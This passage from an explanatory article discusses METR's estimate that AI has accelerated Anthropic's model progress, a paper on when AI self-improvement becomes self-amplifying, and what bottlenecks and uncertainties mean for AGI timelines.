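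METR's report, published less than two months later, found that AI was already having a large effect. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

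These two findings are compatible, and Cunningham is an author of both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes rapid progress from self-amplifying progress.

The paper's model compares how much each improvement helps with the next against how quickly further progress gets harder, and expresses the result as a single number. If each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, an initial gain of one point grows to 2.5 points in total before the effect dies out, so AI can speed up research a lot without causing runaway growth. If each improvement is 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing, although an outsider might not notice any acceleration at first.

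METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Infobae reports that METR would not rule out a true acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In quick polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Most of the gain so far has come from AI assisting people. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

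The most serious limit of the shortcut argument is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. AI could become much better at optimising training while making slower progress at management or nursing, perhaps because there is too little data on those jobs. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress on easily checked tasks may eventually spread to others.

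Even within AI research, faster progress could be temporary, because the part that AI doesn't speed up sets the limit, as with human checking. If that part uses half the computation, eliminating the rest would only double the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

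A new way of learning on the job would probably belong to the second category. In the example with ten teams, it could be the ten-year family that automated research doesn't speed up, in which case AGI would still arrive in year 10 even if the other nine were finished sooner. If automated research tripled the speed of that work from year 4, AGI would arrive in year 6. METR's result makes the earlier date more plausible, but the evidence would be much stronger if the models Anthropic builds with AI's help also needed fewer examples to learn unfamiliar jobs.
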